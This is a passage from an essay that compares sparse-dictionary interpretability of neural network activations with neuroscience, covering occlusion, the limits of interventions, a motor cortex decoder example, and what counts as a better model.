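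Work on hierarchy has followed a similar course. *From Flat to Hierarchical* borrows matching pursuit from the older sparse coding literature. After each step, what remains of the activation is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. The method can therefore fit a general feature first and then a more specific one in the remainder, while its reconstruction is still a weighted sum of atoms.

### Where activations differ from images

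Occlusion is the clearest reason why images are not sums. It has no direct counterpart in a transformer's residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the stream. This guarantees only that the outputs of layers add. A layer could still represent a feature along a curve or encode information in a vector's length. It could even produce the effect of occlusion by outputting the negative of an earlier feature's vector, which would remove that feature. Because layers add their outputs, additivity is more plausible for transformers than for photographs, but researchers still have to test it feature by feature.

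Networks are also much easier to study than brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs, without noise, and can read every connection's weight. They can also change any neuron or weight, and different teams can study exactly the same network. Human V1 has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of the image-recognition network InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct ones, because copies at different positions share weights. Much of Olshausen's unexplained 85% of V1 came from inadequately sampled neurons, a problem that networks avoid because every neuron can be recorded.

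Better access should expose a dictionary's failures sooner, but it doesn't make circuits easy to understand. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every possible subset of 20 neurons would take about a million experiments, and 300 neurons would take more than 10⁹⁰.

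Interventions can also mislead. According to Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing immediately, but permanently damaging the same region disrupts it only temporarily. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does.

Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, argued that researchers have for several years had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on, and that their limited progress is weak evidence that the framework inherited from neuroscience is wrong. Sharkey replied that the right framework might still be close to current ideas. Another commenter, with a background in neuroscience, thought some of the parallels with neuroscience were superficial, because scientists in almost every field switch off parts of a system to see what happens.

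The two fields also fitted dictionaries to different data. Vision scientists modelled images, then asked whether the model resembled the brain. Interpretability researchers fit dictionaries to a network's own activity because they want to divide it into parts that people can read. The closest equivalent in neuroscience is decomposing recorded brain activity, for which neuroscientists still use sparse sums. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes DUNL, a sparse autoencoder that represents a neuron's average activity as a sum of typical responses to events, each with its own timing and strength. It separated the responses of dopamine neurons into components for how valuable a stimulus is and how much it stands out.

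Ba asks whether the components that DUNL and SAEs find are the true ones, so neuroscientists have not solved the identification problem. But they still use such methods, which weakens the argument from history. Sparse sums remained useful for reading neural activity even though linear models of images were incomplete.

### What would count as a better model

Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that machine learning models in neuroscience predict far more accurately than traditional models but provide less understanding. By a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, scientists understand a theory when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. A linear dictionary's decoder meets this criterion because it is easy to see that doubling a latent doubles its contribution to the reconstruction.

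Chirimuuta's example of a false but useful model comes from the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. A 1986 algorithm decodes a movement by adding up the neurons' preferred directions of movement, weighted by their activity. It assumes that each neuron's firing varies with the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the intended one, and that preferred directions are evenly distributed. Researchers now think both assumptions are false.

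A sum of neurons' preferred directions, weighted by their activities, can point the wrong way if those directions are unevenly distributed. Suppose four neurons prefer north, east, south and west, and someone intends to move northeast, at 45° from east. Relative to a baseline, the activities are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71, and the weighted sum is (1.41, 1.41), which points northeast. Adding a second east-preferring neuron changes the sum to (2.12, 1.41), which points 34° from east.

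Researchers nevertheless used the algorithm for nearly three decades. Its errors were obvious when they reconstructed past movements from recordings, but much less obvious when a person or animal used it to control a device in real time, because the brain compensated for the errors. A later method, the Kalman filter, decoded movements better by combining neural activity with a prediction of how the movement would continue. It kept the linear relation between activity and movement, so better decoding did not require a nonlinear model in this case.

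Kästner and Crook (2023) agree in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that deep networks are hard to understand, but deny any fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. Du and colleagues' small two-layer models of V1 give this view some support.

A code can also become more interpretable while predicting about equally well. In a 2012 study that Klindt and colleagues review, Murphy and colleagues compared a sparse, non-negative code for word meanings with a dense code. The two predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but the sparse code scored 92% on a test of interpretability and the dense one scored 46%. Both were linear, so the difference came from sparsity and the ban on negative weights.

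Interpretability needs more than accurate prediction, because an exact copy of a network predicts its behaviour perfectly but explains nothing. So although deep models of V1 show that linear filtering is inaccurate, linear explanations may still be useful. A better test is whether a description correctly predicts what happens when someone changes part of the system. *Trading places* likewise links causal explanation to predictions that hold up under intervention, but adds that one must also measure and manipulate the system's parts.

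By this test, a richer description has sometimes been clearly better. For example, Csordás and colleagues found an onion code in their smallest recurrent networks that was easy to understand, and only edits based on that code worked in those networks. Where researchers find such cases, the precedent from vision applies, and they should replace the assumption that failed. The precedent gives much less reason to expect that a nonlinear model will replace linear dictionaries everywhere.

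The motor cortex example also suggests that a model's usefulness can excuse its inaccuracy only up to a point. The false decoder worked well partly because its user could see each error and correct for it. A researcher who tests a latent by experiment gets similar feedback, but one who only reads a list of active latents does not, and can miss errors in the dictionary.
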